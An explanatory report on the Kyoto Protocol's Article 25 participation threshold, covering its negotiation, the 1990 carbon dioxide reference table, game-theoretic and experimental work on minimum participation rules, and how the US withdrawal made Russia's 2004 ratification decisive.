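# The Kyoto Protocol's entry-into-force threshold and Russia's deciding ratification

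## The Kyoto Protocol and its two conditions for entry into force

The Kyoto Protocol is a treaty in which developed countries accepted binding limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Governments adopted it in Kyoto, Japan, on 11 December 1997, but it did not enter into force, meaning that it did not bind the states that had ratified it, until 16 February 2005. Its text required that enough countries ratify it first, including enough of the large emitters. A state ratifies the treaty, formally consenting to be bound by it, by depositing an instrument (in effect a signed declaration) with the Secretary-General of the United Nations, who is the treaty's depositary.

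A treaty's participation threshold is the minimum participation it requires before it enters into force. Kyoto's threshold required at least 55 states to ratify, and the developed countries among them had to account for at least 55 per cent of developed-country carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Small states could meet the first condition together, and mostly did. The second depended on a few large emitters, and after the United States withdrew in 2001 it depended on Russia, which ratified on 18 November 2004. Anyone drafting a treaty whose value depends on a few powerful states, such as an agreement to halt the training of the most capable AI models, faces the same design problem.

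### The convention and its Protocol

A protocol, in this sense, is a treaty that builds on an earlier one, and the Kyoto Protocol builds on the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). According to the convention's secretariat (UNFCCC 2002), governments adopted the convention in New York on 9 May 1992, it had 166 signatures by June 1993, and it entered into force on 21 March 1994. It aims to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate. The international lawyer Laurence Boisson de Chazournes explains in *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* that the convention's duties are loose, since developed countries were only to aim at bringing their emissions back to 1990 levels.

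Annex I of the convention names those countries, which are the developed states and the former communist states of Europe. Kyoto's threshold depends almost entirely on this list. Annex I countries carry the heavier duties under the convention, and only they received emission targets under the Protocol.

The convention's parties met for the first time in Berlin in 1995, judged the existing commitments inadequate, and opened negotiations on stricter ones for the Annex I countries through a decision called the Berlin Mandate. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks, many delegates saw this decision as the central issue of the meeting. Boisson de Chazournes writes that in the negotiations that followed, the United States was willing to stabilise emissions but opposed cutting them, European states were ready to make cuts of up to 15 per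 cent if the United States matched them, and developing countries demanded strict limits for rich countries but refused any for themselves.

The compromise was an overall cut of at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels, averaged over the five years from 2008 to 2012. Annex B of the Protocol lists each country's target as a percentage of its 1990 emissions (some former communist countries could use a different base year). The target is 92 for the European Community and its members, 93 for the United States, 94 for Japan and Canada, 100 for Russia and Ukraine, 108 for Australia and 110 for Iceland. A country's allowance for the whole period is its base-year emissions multiplied by its target percentage and then by five. A country with a target of 94 that emitted 100 units in 1990 may therefore emit 470 units over the five years. If it emits less, it may sell the difference to another country with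 a target or keep it for later.

Developing countries could also ratify, and many did, but they took on no targets by doing so. Ratification therefore required little of most countries.

### From adoption to entry into force

Adopting a treaty fixes its text but does not bind any state to it. States then sign the treaty to show that they intend to ratify it. The Protocol was open for signature at UN headquarters in New York from 16 March 1998 to 15 March 1999 and received 84 signatures. The United States signed on 12 November 1998 but never ratified, so the Protocol never bound it.

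In this report, "ratification" also covers acceptance, approval and accession, which have the same legal effect under the treaty. Some states "accept" or "approve" for reasons of domestic constitutional law, and a state that missed the signing period "accedes". Iceland, for instance, never signed but acceded on 23 May 2002, and its accession counted as much as any other state's ratification.

Two features of the text made ratification a weightier decision. Article 26 forbids reservations, the statements states often use to exempt themselves from parts of a treaty, so a government that wanted better terms had to get other governments to agree to them before it ratified. States also could not apply the Protocol provisionally before it entered into force. Australia had proposed allowing this, but the negotiators left it out of their final draft.

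Many signatories held off ratifying at first because the 1997 text left the rules for emissions trading and much else to later negotiation. Boisson de Chazournes notes that governments were reluctant to commit themselves before they could see those rules. The parties settled them only in November 2001, in the decisions known as the Marrakesh Accords. The dates of the individual deposits below come from the United Nations depositary record.

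| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 December 1997 | The Kyoto conference adopts the Protocol |
| 16 March 1998 | The signing period opens |
| 17 September 1998 | Fiji signs and ratifies on the same day, the first state to ratify |
| 15 March 1999 | The signing period closes |
| 2001 | The United States withdraws from the process |
| 19 March 2001 | Romania ratifies, the first country with an emission target to do so |
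| November 2001 | The parties agree the Marrakesh Accords |
| 23 May 2002 | Iceland becomes the 55th state to ratify |
| 31 May 2002 | The European Community and its 15 members ratify |
| 4 June 2002 | Japan ratifies |
| 17 December 2002 | Canada ratifies |
| 18 November 2004 | Russia ratifies |
| 16 February 2005 | The Protocol enters into force |

### Article 25, piece by piece

The threshold is in Article 25, which the Centre for International Law's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) gives in full. Paragraph 1 sets two conditions and a waiting period. At least 55 parties to the convention must deposit their instruments, and the Annex I countries among them must have accounted for at least 55 per cent of all Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Protocol takes effect ninety days after both conditions are met.

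**The party-count condition.** Each party to the 1992 convention that ratified counted as one, whatever its size and whether or not it had a target, so Tuvalu's ratification counted as much as Japan's. The total was 47 on 18 February 2002, according to the Irish government's answer to a parliamentary question from the deputy Trevor Sargent (Oireachtas, 2002). Cuba, Mali, Uganda and a few others followed in the spring, and Iceland's accession in May brought the total to 55.

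Only three of those 55 states, Romania, the Czech Republic and Iceland, counted towards the share condition, and together they held about 2.5 per cent. If the party count had been the only condition, the Protocol would have entered into force on 21 August 2002, covering almost none of the developed world's emissions. By the time Russia ratified, more than 120 states had done so, over twice the required number, but the additional ratifications by small and developing states over two and a half years had not affected the date of entry into force.

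Accounts of Kyoto most often get the **share condition** wrong, usually by writing "greenhouse gases" instead of "carbon dioxide" or "world emissions" instead of "Annex I emissions". Article 25 limits the emissions it counts in three ways.

The emissions threshold counts only carbon dioxide, although the emission targets cover six gases (carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and three groups of industrial fluorinated gases), converted to a common scale. A country such as New Zealand, where much of the warming effect comes from methane and farming, therefore counted for less than it would have under a threshold based on all six.

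A country's weight towards the threshold depended only on its 1990 emissions, so later changes in its emissions did not affect it. This favoured Russia in particular. Its industry contracted sharply after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and its emissions fell, but its weight in 2004 was still based on its 1990 emissions.

The last limit is that the share counts only Annex I countries. It is the emissions of the Annex I countries that have ratified, divided by the emissions of all Annex I countries. India ratified on 26 August 2002 and China four days later. Together they had more than a third of the world's population, but because neither is an Annex I country, their ratifications raised the party count by two without changing the share.

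The Protocol was to enter into force on the ninetieth day after both conditions were met, in either order. Russia's deposit on 18 November 2004 met the second condition, so the Protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005. On that day it became binding on every state that had ratified by 18 November, including Fiji, which had waited for more than six years. Under paragraph 3, a state that ratified later was bound from the ninetieth day after its own deposit. Indonesia deposited its instrument on 3 December 2004, before the Protocol was in force, and was bound from 3 March 2005, about two weeks after the others.

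Some errors about the Protocol's entry into force are common. Facts Day's *Iceland's 2002 signature finally triggered the world's most important climate treaty* makes three: it credits Iceland with bringing the Protocol into force, calls Iceland's accession a signature, and describes the share as one of global carbon emissions. A mistake on the UN's own legal website is more surprising. The introductory note by Boisson de Chazournes sets out both conditions correctly, but the procedural history printed with it dates entry into force from the deposit of the fifty-fifth instrument, which came two and a half years before Russia's. The procedural history also refers to Annex I "to the Protocol", although Annex I belongs to the convention.

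### The reference table

Paragraph 2 of Article 25 fixed the emissions figures used to calculate the percentage, which states could otherwise have disputed for years. It defines total Annex I emissions for 1990 as the amount that the Annex I countries had reported by the date of adoption, 11 December 1997, in the first national reports required by the convention. Neither later corrections to a country's statistics nor a report submitted after that date could change the country's weight in the calculation.

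The resulting reference table fills the last page of document FCCC/CP/1997/7/Add.1, an addendum to the official conference report. A UN library record, UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its 3rd session* (1998), dates the document to 25 March 1998. The table is an annex to the report, not part of the Protocol, whose only annexes are the list of gases and sources (A) and the list of targets (B). It covers 34 countries and gives each one's emissions in gigagrams (thousands of tonnes) and its percentage of the total. The main entries are below, converted to millions of tonnes. The rows for the EU as a whole and for the smaller countries are sums of the individual entries.

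| Country or group | Carbon dioxide in 1990 (million tonnes) | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,957 | 36.1 |
| The 15 EU members together | 3,326 | 24.2 |
| – Germany | 1,012 | 7.4 |
| – United Kingdom | 584 | 4.3 |
| Russia | 2,389 | 17.4 |
| Japan | 1,173 | 8.5 |
| Canada | 457 | 3.3 |
| Poland | 415 | 3.0 |
| Australia | 289 | 2.1 |
| 13 other countries together | 721 | 5.3 |
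| Total | 13,728 | 100.0 |

Fifty-five per cent of the total is about 7,551 million tonnes. The United States and Russia account for more than half of the total, while the 13 smallest entries outside the EU, from Romania and the Czech Republic down to Monaco at 71,000 tonnes, make up about a twentieth. Iceland, whose accession brought the number of parties up to the required level, has a share of 0.0 per cent after rounding.

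The figures exclude carbon dioxide from land use, such as forest clearing, and the carbon that growing forests absorb. According to a note to the table, some countries had reported these data, but in different ways, so the secretariat could not add them up. This created another difference between the threshold and the targets. Under Article 3(7), a country where land use was a net source of emissions in 1990 includes those emissions in the baseline for its target, and Australia declared when it ratified that it was eligible to do so. Land clearing therefore increased the amount Australia could emit under its target, but did not count towards its 2.1 per cent share of the emissions used for the threshold.

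### Who counted, and for how much

Both the European Community, then the EU's treaty party, and its member states could join the Protocol, so the same emissions might have been counted twice. To prevent this, paragraph 4 of Article 25 provides that the instrument of such an organisation does not count in addition to those of its members. The United Nations' *European Union Presents 16 Instruments of Ratification of Kyoto Protocol* describes the ceremony on 31 May 2002, at which the 15 member states and the European Commission submitted their instruments together. Only the member states' instruments counted towards the threshold, adding 15 parties and 24.2 per cent of the relevant emissions. Margot Wallström, the European environment commissioner, told a United Nations press briefing that day that a substantial portion of the developed countries still had to ratify.

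In the following days, *Kyoto Protocol gets a boost as Japan and EU ratify pact*, in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reported that 74 nations had ratified and that they accounted for 35.8 per cent of industrialised countries' emissions. The depositary record gives 74 only if it includes the Community's own instrument, which does not count towards the Article 25 total, so the relevant number was 73. The 35.8 per cent matches the sum of the table's rounded percentages, while the tonnages give 36.0. Small discrepancies like these are common in the literature on Kyoto. Adding the rounded shares puts the total after Russia's ratification at 61.6 per cent and adding the tonnages puts it at 61.8, but neither difference came close to affecting the outcome.

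The gaps in the table look more serious, because it covers only 34 of the 38 states with Annex B targets. Croatia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Ukraine had not submitted a first national report by 11 December 1997, so their emissions did not count toward the emissions threshold. Their ratifications counted only toward the required number of parties, as a developing country's would. (Belarus and Turkey, also in Annex I, had not yet joined the convention when the Protocol was adopted, and received neither a target nor a weight.) Ukraine was by far the largest of the four missing countries, and it ratified on 12 April 2004, seven months before Russia. One might suspect that Ukraine's missing report gave Russia its decisive position.

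The arithmetic rules this out. Just before Russia's deposit, the Annex I countries that had ratified held 6,093 million tonnes of the 13,728 in the table, or 44.4 per cent. They were 1,457 million tonnes short of the threshold. Including Ukraine would have raised the ratifiers' emissions, but it would have raised the Annex I total by the same amount, and 55 per cent of that increase would have gone into a higher threshold. Each additional Ukrainian tonne would therefore have closed the gap by only 0.45 of a tonne. If *x* stands for Ukraine's emissions in 1990, in millions of tonnes, the ratifiers could have done without Russia only if

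(6,093 + *x*) / (13,728 + *x*) ≥ 0.55

which requires *x* to be at least about 3,240. Russia's own entry is 2,389. Ukraine, with about a third of Russia's population, would have had to emit a third more than Russia did. Suppose instead, generously, that its emissions had equalled Germany's 1,012 million tonnes. The ratifiers' share would have risen from 44.4 to 48.2 per cent, and the Protocol would still have waited for Russia. Lithuania and Slovenia had also ratified by then, but the 3,240 million tonnes is what all three countries would have needed between them, and two states of a few million people each could not have supplied the rest.

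## Why treaties set a participation threshold

Negotiators argued over the numbers in Article 25 until the final plenary of the Kyoto conference. A low threshold would have brought the Protocol into force sooner, but it could have bound a few countries to costly cuts while their competitors stayed out. Raising the threshold would have reduced that risk but allowed one or two large emitters to stop the treaty from taking effect.

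### How the negotiators arrived at 55 and 55

Eight governments or groups had proposed rules by the spring of 1997. The right-hand column below is an inference from how each rule would have worked.

| Proposer | Condition for entry into force | What the rule would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance of Small Island States | 30 parties | A long delay, or a block by large emitters |
| Switzerland | 20 parties | The same |
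| European Union | A number of parties, not yet decided | The same |
| Russia | The rule of the 1992 convention, which was 50 parties | The same |
| Japan | A certain number of Annex I countries | A treaty in force among countries without targets |
| United States | Parties with a set percentage of world emissions | A treaty in force while large emitters, including developing ones, stayed out |
| Norway | 50 parties, and 75 per cent of Annex I emissions | Entry into force with few parties or with few of the developed countries' emissions |
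| Iran and others | All Annex I countries, after they had carried out their duties under the convention | Any developed country staying out |

Russia's own proposal, a simple count of parties, would have given it no leverage at all.

Norway's combination of two conditions, which negotiators called a "double trigger", gained support over the summer, and Japan adopted a version of it. Countries still disagreed about whose emissions to count, which gases to include and what level to set. The United States wanted to count the emissions of all parties, while Norway wanted to count only those of Annex I countries. Both wanted to include all greenhouse gases, but Japan wanted only carbon dioxide. Japan and Norway supported the proposed level of three-quarters.

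Raúl Estrada Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, used an absolute quantity of emissions in his October 1997 draft. He proposed a threshold of 50 parties that had together emitted three gigatonnes of carbon in 1990, a little under half of the world total. An earlier version had required half of total emissions, but participants found this too imprecise because developing countries had not officially reported their emissions and there was no agreed world total. Most Annex I countries had submitted figures, so a share of Annex I emissions was much easier to define.

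According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Report of the Third Conference of the Parties* (1997), two options for the threshold reached the full committee at Kyoto. Both required a certain number of ratifications. One also required the ratifying countries to account for a percentage of carbon dioxide emissions, while the other required them to make up a percentage of the Annex I countries, counting Russia and Monaco equally. Most delegations preferred the emissions option. Japan and Canada wanted it set at 75 per cent, but the G-77 and China, the developing countries' negotiating group, rejected anything above 50. The group was willing to accept the other option, with 50 ratifications and 60 per cent of Annex I countries.

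Estrada had a footnote added to warn ministers that a 75 per cent threshold would give one party a veto. Only the United States was large enough to have one, though the footnote did not name it. A country can block a 75 per cent threshold alone if it holds more than 25 per cent of the total, and the United States held 36.1 per cent.

In his next draft, on 9 December, Estrada proposed 60 parties and 60 per cent, which was roughly midway between the positions and gave no single country a veto. He reduced both numbers to 55 in the United Nations draft of 10 December, moving them closer to what the developing countries wanted. In the final plenary, Canada asked for 65 per cent and Japan for 60, while the Marshall Islands asked him to keep 55. Estrada ruled that there was no consensus for a change.

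Canada's figure of 65 per cent would have restored the American veto, because the other Annex I countries together accounted for only 63.9 per cent of emissions. The American withdrawal in 2001 would then have prevented the Protocol from entering into force, whatever Russia did. At 55 per cent, no country could block the treaty alone if all the others ratified, but the United States and Russia could still block it together.

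### The free-rider problem

The negotiators could have avoided these disputes by letting the Protocol bind each country as soon as it ratified. They set a threshold because climate protection is a public good, so a country benefits from other countries' emissions cuts whether or not it makes any of its own. Each government therefore does best as a free rider, benefiting from others' cuts without making any itself.

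Suppose ten equal states can each make one cut in emissions. Each cut costs the state that makes it 1 and gives all ten states a benefit of 0.25 each. If all ten cut, each state receives 2.5 at a cost of 1, so each gains 1.5 and together they gain 15. But a state deciding alone loses 0.75 by cutting, however many others cut, because its own cut costs it 1 and returns only 0.25 to it. As a result, no state cuts, and the ten miss out on the joint gain of 15.

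A treaty that binds each state on ratification still gives no state a reason to join. If nine states have already ratified, the tenth gains 1.5 by joining and 2.25 by staying out, and every state can make the same comparison.

Now suppose the treaty binds only once all ten states have ratified. If nine have ratified, the tenth gains 1.5 by joining them and nothing by staying out, because nobody cuts without it. If some of the others have not ratified, it loses nothing by ratifying, because the treaty does not yet bind. Ratifying can therefore only help. The clause also protects states that ratify early, since they do not have to cut until the rest have ratified.

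A lower threshold works the same way, but only for as many states as it requires. If *k* states join, each member gains 0.25*k* − 1 and each state outside gains 0.25*k*. Four members only break even, so at least five must join for members to be better off.

| Threshold | Gain of each member | Gain of each state outside | Total gain of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 7.5 |
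| 6 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 12.0 |
| 9 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 1.50 | – | 15.0 |

Once enough states have joined, one more would again give up 1 to gain 0.25, so in this game the threshold sets a maximum for participation as well as a minimum.

Any threshold below ten also leaves the states to settle which of them will join. Each would prefer to stay out, and the surest way is to refuse early, so that the undecided states have to join or see the treaty fail. David McEvoy, in *Not it* (2010), tested this with groups of people playing for money and found that players rushed to opt out more often when the reward for free riding was larger.

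### What number would states choose?

*Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) examines why states that want to free ride accept a rule that stops them. In its model, governments first agree unanimously on a minimum level of participation and then decide simultaneously whether to join. The minimum is binding and sustains the treaty, which may cover only some of the countries.

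McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, give a simpler version of the reasoning. When governments choose the threshold, none of them knows whether it will end up as a member or a free rider. If every state has the same chance of being a member, each state's expected gain is the average over all ten, which in the game above is 0.15 for every cut the treaty secures. That average is 0.75 with a threshold of five and 1.5 with a threshold of ten, so all ten states would vote for ten. A state's preference may change once it knows that it could be the one left outside, so it is easier to agree on a strict threshold before states know which of them will be members.

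That calculation assumes that every government will ratify if doing so is in its interest. In practice a parliament may refuse, or an election may bring in a government that dislikes the treaty. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, presents minimum participation rules as an answer to this kind of uncertainty about whether others will cooperate. But uncertainty also makes a very high threshold risky. Suppose that each of the ten states has a 5 per cent chance of being unable to ratify, whatever its interests. All ten can then ratify only about 60 per cent of the time, which reduces the expected total gain under a threshold of ten from 15 to 9.0. A threshold of nine can be met 91 per cent of the time and gives an expected gain of 12.3, compared with 11.9 for a threshold of eight. The best threshold in this example is therefore nine, even if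 one state then benefits without joining.

*Creating a good atmosphere* (Black, Levi and de Meza, 1993) applied minimum participation to climate change well before Kyoto. Much of the later work assumes that all countries are identical, a serious limitation for a treaty among states as different as Monaco and the United States. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2009) extends the analysis of Carraro and colleagues to unequal countries under different rules for sharing the gains.

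The sharing rule matters because a threshold gives a state no reason to ratify a treaty that would leave it worse off. Suppose that one of the ten states values each cut at 0.08, perhaps because its climate is cold, while the others still value it at 0.25. If all ten cut, this state gains 0.8 from the cuts but spends 1 on its own, a net loss of 0.2. It will refuse to ratify even though its refusal ends the treaty. The other nine would gain 13.5 in total and could easily compensate it, but the treaty needs a way to arrange the payments.

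Governments' preferences seem to depend on their bargaining position. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016) reports a worldwide survey of delegates to the climate negotiations, in which small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour large membership requirements. This fits the game-theoretic model, because a small state has no other way to make large ones join. It fits the drafting of Article 25 less well. There, the small island states asked for a threshold of only 30 parties and then resisted a higher emissions share, perhaps because they feared delay more than free riding.

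The models also assume that states that ratify will comply, and that a treaty that misses its threshold cannot be renegotiated. The second assumption matters most for Kyoto. Suppose a ten-state treaty fails because one state stays out, but the other nine can meet again the next day. Each of the nine would gain 1.25 by going ahead without it and nothing by giving up, so they lower the threshold to nine. The state that stayed out now gains 2.25, instead of the 1.5 it would have gained by ratifying. If it expects the others to do this, it has no reason to ratify in the first place, and the same is true of each of the other nine.

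A threshold of five would also pass this test. If one of the five states leaves, the other four gain nothing by continuing, so their threat to abandon the treaty is credible. But a treaty among five secures only half of the possible gain. The more a threshold could achieve, the more the remaining states would lose by abandoning the treaty when one state refuses to take part, and the less likely they are to abandon it.

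### An experiment with groups of six

McEvoy and colleagues tested the theory on 72 people in twelve groups of six, which stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, every player chose whether to make a single contribution. Contributing cost the player 10 and paid 4.5 to each member of the group, so a player who contributed alone lost 5.5. If all six contributed, each earned 27, compared with 10 if no one did.

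Each round began with a vote on the threshold. Players had 60 seconds to choose a number from one to six, and they could see each other's choices and change their own. The number with the most votes became the threshold. Players then had another 60 seconds to join or refuse, and could not change their decision. The screen showed how many others had joined, refused or not yet decided, so players could tell when their own choice would decide whether the threshold was met. If enough people joined, the members contributed. Otherwise everyone kept 10 and the round ended.

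In half of the groups every contribution counted, so the best result was for all six players to join. In the other half contributions beyond the third added nothing, so the group earned most if three players contributed and the other three benefited without contributing. Within each half, the economists also compared groups of identical players with groups in which three people received 5 from each contribution and three received 4. These unequal payoffs had no statistically significant effect on how often players reached an agreement.

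| | Six contributions needed for the best result | Three contributions enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds played | 120 | 120 |
| Rounds in which the group chose the best threshold | 86 | 59 |
| Rounds in which that threshold was chosen and met | 82 | 28 |
| Rounds with an agreement of any size | 102 (85 per cent) | 57 (47.5 per cent) |
| Average earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5 per cent | 68.7 per cent |

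The last row understates the difference because players earned something even without an agreement. Groups that never cooperated would have earned 37 per cent of the maximum in the left-hand column and 54 per cent in the right-hand one. Above that baseline, the groups that needed everyone earned about 80 per cent of the possible gain, and those that needed only three earned about 32 per cent.

When all six were necessary, the rule worked almost exactly as the theory predicts. Groups that chose a threshold of six met it in 95 per cent of cases, and most of the shortfall came from groups that had voted for a lower number. McEvoy and colleagues compare their 87.5 per cent with the 22 to 60.5 per cent recorded in three earlier experiments that had similar incentives but no such vote. They did not test groups without the vote themselves, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

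The rule worked much less well when three contributions were enough. Groups still often chose a threshold of six, in 31 of the 120 rounds. This didn't raise members' earnings, which were 13.5 each whether three people joined or six. It only prevented others from free riding, which would have earned them 23.5. When groups chose a threshold of three, they met it less than half the time. In 29 of the 31 failures, the agreement failed because someone who had voted for a threshold of three or more refused to join when the result depended on them. Eighteen of these refusals came from people who had voted for three.

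Refusing cost such a player 3.5, so a wish to earn more in that round cannot explain it. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that some people dislike being worse off than others. A member of a group of three gained 3.5, while each of the three free riders gained 13.5. In the model they use, from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a player refuses this bargain if one unit of average disadvantage bothers them at least as much as losing about 0.58 of a unit of their own. Fehr and Schmidt estimated that this figure is above 0.5 for at least 40 per cent of people, so an ordinary group could easily include someone close to refusing.

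The same six people met for 20 rounds, so a player might instead have refused in one round to try to make somebody else pay in the next. But players still often blocked profitable agreements in a later version that changed the groups between rounds, which removes most of that motive. McEvoy and Stranlund, in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, also found that profitable agreements formed less often when the inequality between members and free riders was greater. Together these results favour the fairness explanation.

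A lower threshold is not necessarily easier to meet. A laboratory experiment compared a rule requiring everyone to join, a rule requiring only some to join, and a rule that required everyone at first but allowed a smaller group if that failed. The two weaker rules did not produce more agreements than the rule requiring everyone.

The less successful treatment is more relevant to Kyoto, because Kyoto's threshold allowed large emitters to stay outside and still benefit. However, the experiment tested students in a laboratory rather than governments, and twelve groups is a small sample. The players also could not pay one another, so a player whose participation was necessary could join or refuse but could not demand payment for joining.

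### The price of an indispensable ratification

A participation threshold discourages free riding because a state knows that its refusal to ratify may keep the treaty from taking effect. But the other states know this too, so they have a reason to offer it concessions in return for ratifying. A state is pivotal if, given what the others have done, its ratification alone decides whether the threshold is met. A pivotal state that delays or withholds ratification to obtain concessions is called a holdout.

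The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that when a decision needs everyone's agreement, each participant can gain by bargaining stubbornly, because the others cannot proceed without that participant's consent. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, found support for this in an experiment that compared unanimity with majority rule. Individual players rejected offers more often under unanimity, and the groups lost more through delay.

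How much a holdout can obtain depends on whether another state could take its place. If the threshold for the ten equal states is nine and eight have ratified, either of the remaining two, R and U, can complete the treaty. If R demands a payment, the eight can ask U instead. The state that joins will gain 1.25 and the one left outside will gain 2.25, so each would rather the other joined. A payment of 1 makes up the difference. If R asks for more, U has a reason to offer its own ratification for less.

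Now suppose that U announces that it will never ratify. R has become indispensable. Without R nobody cuts and nobody gains, while with R the eight ratifiers gain 1.25 each, or 10 together. They would be better off paying any sum below 10 than letting the treaty fail, so **10 is the most that R can extract from them**. Including its own gain from the treaty, R would finish with 11.25. U would receive 2.25 for doing nothing, and the eight states that ratified promptly would have nothing left. (U benefits as well and could in theory add to the payment, but a state that has just rejected the treaty is an unlikely contributor.)

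R's emissions, costs and benefits are the same in both cases, but the most it can demand rises from 1 to 10 because another state has left.

R is unlikely to get the full 10, because it would lose its own gain of 1.25 if the treaty failed. If it were convinced that no payment was coming, it would do best to ratify without one. An even split of the combined gain would give R a payment of about 4.4. The result depends largely on which side can wait longer. A state with little to gain from the treaty loses little by delaying, and the ratifiers are in a weak position if they face a deadline or have told their voters that the treaty will succeed.

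The ratifiers would be much better protected from R's demands if they could go ahead without it. Eight states cutting alone gain 1 each, compared with 1.25 if R joins, so R's ratification is worth only 0.25 to each of them, and the most they would pay for it together falls from 10 to 2. But R would gain 2 by staying outside and only 1.25 by joining, so it will not ratify unless it receives at least 0.75. Letting the treaty take effect without R removes most of R's bargaining power but gives it a reason to free-ride. This trade-off is the basic difficulty with participation thresholds, whatever number is chosen.

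Instead of money, R could ask to count towards the threshold without making its cut. That would save it a cost of 1 and lose it a benefit of 0.25, leaving it 0.75 better off than an ordinary member. Every other state would lose 0.25, and the total gain would fall from 13.5 to 12. A cash payment would only redistribute the total gain, whereas a weaker obligation reduces it. The weaker obligation may still be easier to agree on, since no government has to budget for it.

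The other governments also have to judge whether a reluctant state really needs compensation. A state that values each cut at 0.08 would lose 0.28 from a treaty with nine members, and can reasonably ask for that much. A state that values each cut at 0.25 would gain from the same treaty, but it can obtain a payment by claiming to value each cut at only 0.08. Both would delay, complain about their costs and ratify after receiving something, so the other governments cannot tell from behaviour alone which of them was bluffing.

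## Who could block entry into force, before and after the US withdrawal

The Kyoto Protocol could not enter into force until the Annex I countries that had ratified it accounted for at least 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, so countries that together held more than 45 per cent could block it by staying out. No country was large enough to do this alone in 1997, but Russia could once the United States rejected the Protocol in March 2001.

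### Blocking groups in 1997

In the reference table that UNFCCC published with the conference report, 45 per cent of the total is 6,178 million tonnes. The United States accounted for 4,957 million tonnes, so to block entry into force it needed partners that together accounted for more than 8.9 per cent of the total.

| Countries staying out | Combined share (per cent) | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|
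| United States | 36.1 | No |
| United States and Russia | 53.5 | Yes |
| United States and the EU | 60.3 | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 44.7 | No |
| United States, Japan and Canada | 48.0 | Yes |
| Russia and the EU | 41.6 | No |
| Russia, the EU and Japan | 50.2 | Yes |
| All except the United States and Russia | 46.5 | Yes |

If the EU's members are counted separately, the United States and Russia were the only two countries that could together block entry into force. The United States and Japan had 44.7 per cent of the total (44.6 if their rounded shares are added), which was 47 million tonnes too little to block. Any country with 0.4 per cent, such as Slovakia or Denmark, would have made up the difference.

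The United States had potential partners in blocking the Protocol. *International Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* (Dessai, Lacasta and Vincent, 2003) describes the Umbrella Group, an informal coalition that formed after Kyoto and included the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Russia and Ukraine. Its members accounted for 67.9 per cent of the emissions in the table. Even without Russia they accounted for 50.5 per cent, enough to block entry into force if they all refused to ratify.

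### The American withdrawal

The US Senate had made American ratification unlikely before the Kyoto conference began. In mid-1997 it passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution (Senate Resolution 98) by 95 votes to none. The resolution opposed any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set limits for the United States without setting them for developing countries in the same period. The developing countries replied that the Berlin Mandate had excluded them from new commitments, and the Protocol imposed none on them.

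An American president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators voting approve it. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change*, a 2005 briefing for Congress, explains that the Clinton administration signed the Protocol in November 1998 partly to revive talks that were losing momentum. The administration never sent the Protocol to the Senate, because the condition on developing countries had not been met.

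George W. Bush took office in January 2001. On 13 March he wrote to four senators that he opposed the Protocol because it exempted "80 percent of the world" and would damage the economy, citing the Senate's vote. His administration formally rejected the treaty later that month. This is usually called a withdrawal, although the United States had never legally been a party to the treaty.

The economists Böhringer and Vogt, in *The Dismantling of a Breakthrough*, argue that the United States would probably have ended up outside the Protocol under a President Gore too. They used a model of world trade and energy use to estimate what compliance would cost in 2010. Meeting the original US target entirely through domestic cuts would cost 92 dollars per person a year. Under the looser rules that the other countries agreed later in 2001, the cost was still 49 dollars. They found no American estimate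 of what voters might accept paying, so they used a 1994 Swiss survey, which gave about 17 dollars. That is weak evidence about American voters, but the Senate's vote also suggests that Gore would have failed to win ratification, which required 67 votes if all 100 senators voted.

The EU's environment ministers responded by promising to pursue ratification with or without the United States. European and Japanese delegations failed to change Bush's mind in Washington, and a European delegation then left for Moscow, Tehran, Beijing and Tokyo. Iran chaired the developing countries' group that year, and China's support carried political weight. But of the four countries, only Russia and Japan could help meet the emissions-share condition, which is why Dessai and colleagues identify them as the key countries.

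### What the other countries could spare

After the US decision, the emissions total used for the 55 per cent threshold still included American emissions. The other 33 countries in the table accounted for 63.9 per cent of that total, so they could meet the threshold only if those that did not ratify accounted for no more than 8.9 per cent, or 1,221 million tonnes.

After the US withdrew, Russia, with 17.4 per cent of the emissions counted towards the threshold, could block entry into force alone. So could the EU, with 24.2 per cent, but unlike Russia it had already promised to ratify, so nobody had to offer it concessions.

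Japan, with 8.5 per cent, was again 47 million tonnes too small to block alone, but it could block with either Canada (11.9 per cent together) or Australia (10.7). Böhringer and Vogt write that the Protocol could no longer enter into force if either Russia or the group of Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand stayed out. This is correct, but the group held 14.2 per cent, far more than it needed to block. Without Japan, the other three held only 5.6 per cent and could not block. Böhringer and Vogt attribute the concessions that these four countries and Russia won later in 2001 to their new power to block.

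Australia was the first country to follow the United States, according to Dessai and colleagues, and in 2002 it said it would not ratify either. This reduced the spare share from 8.9 to 6.8 per cent. Japan could then have blocked entry into force alone, but it ratified on 4 June 2002, so it had little or no time to use this power.

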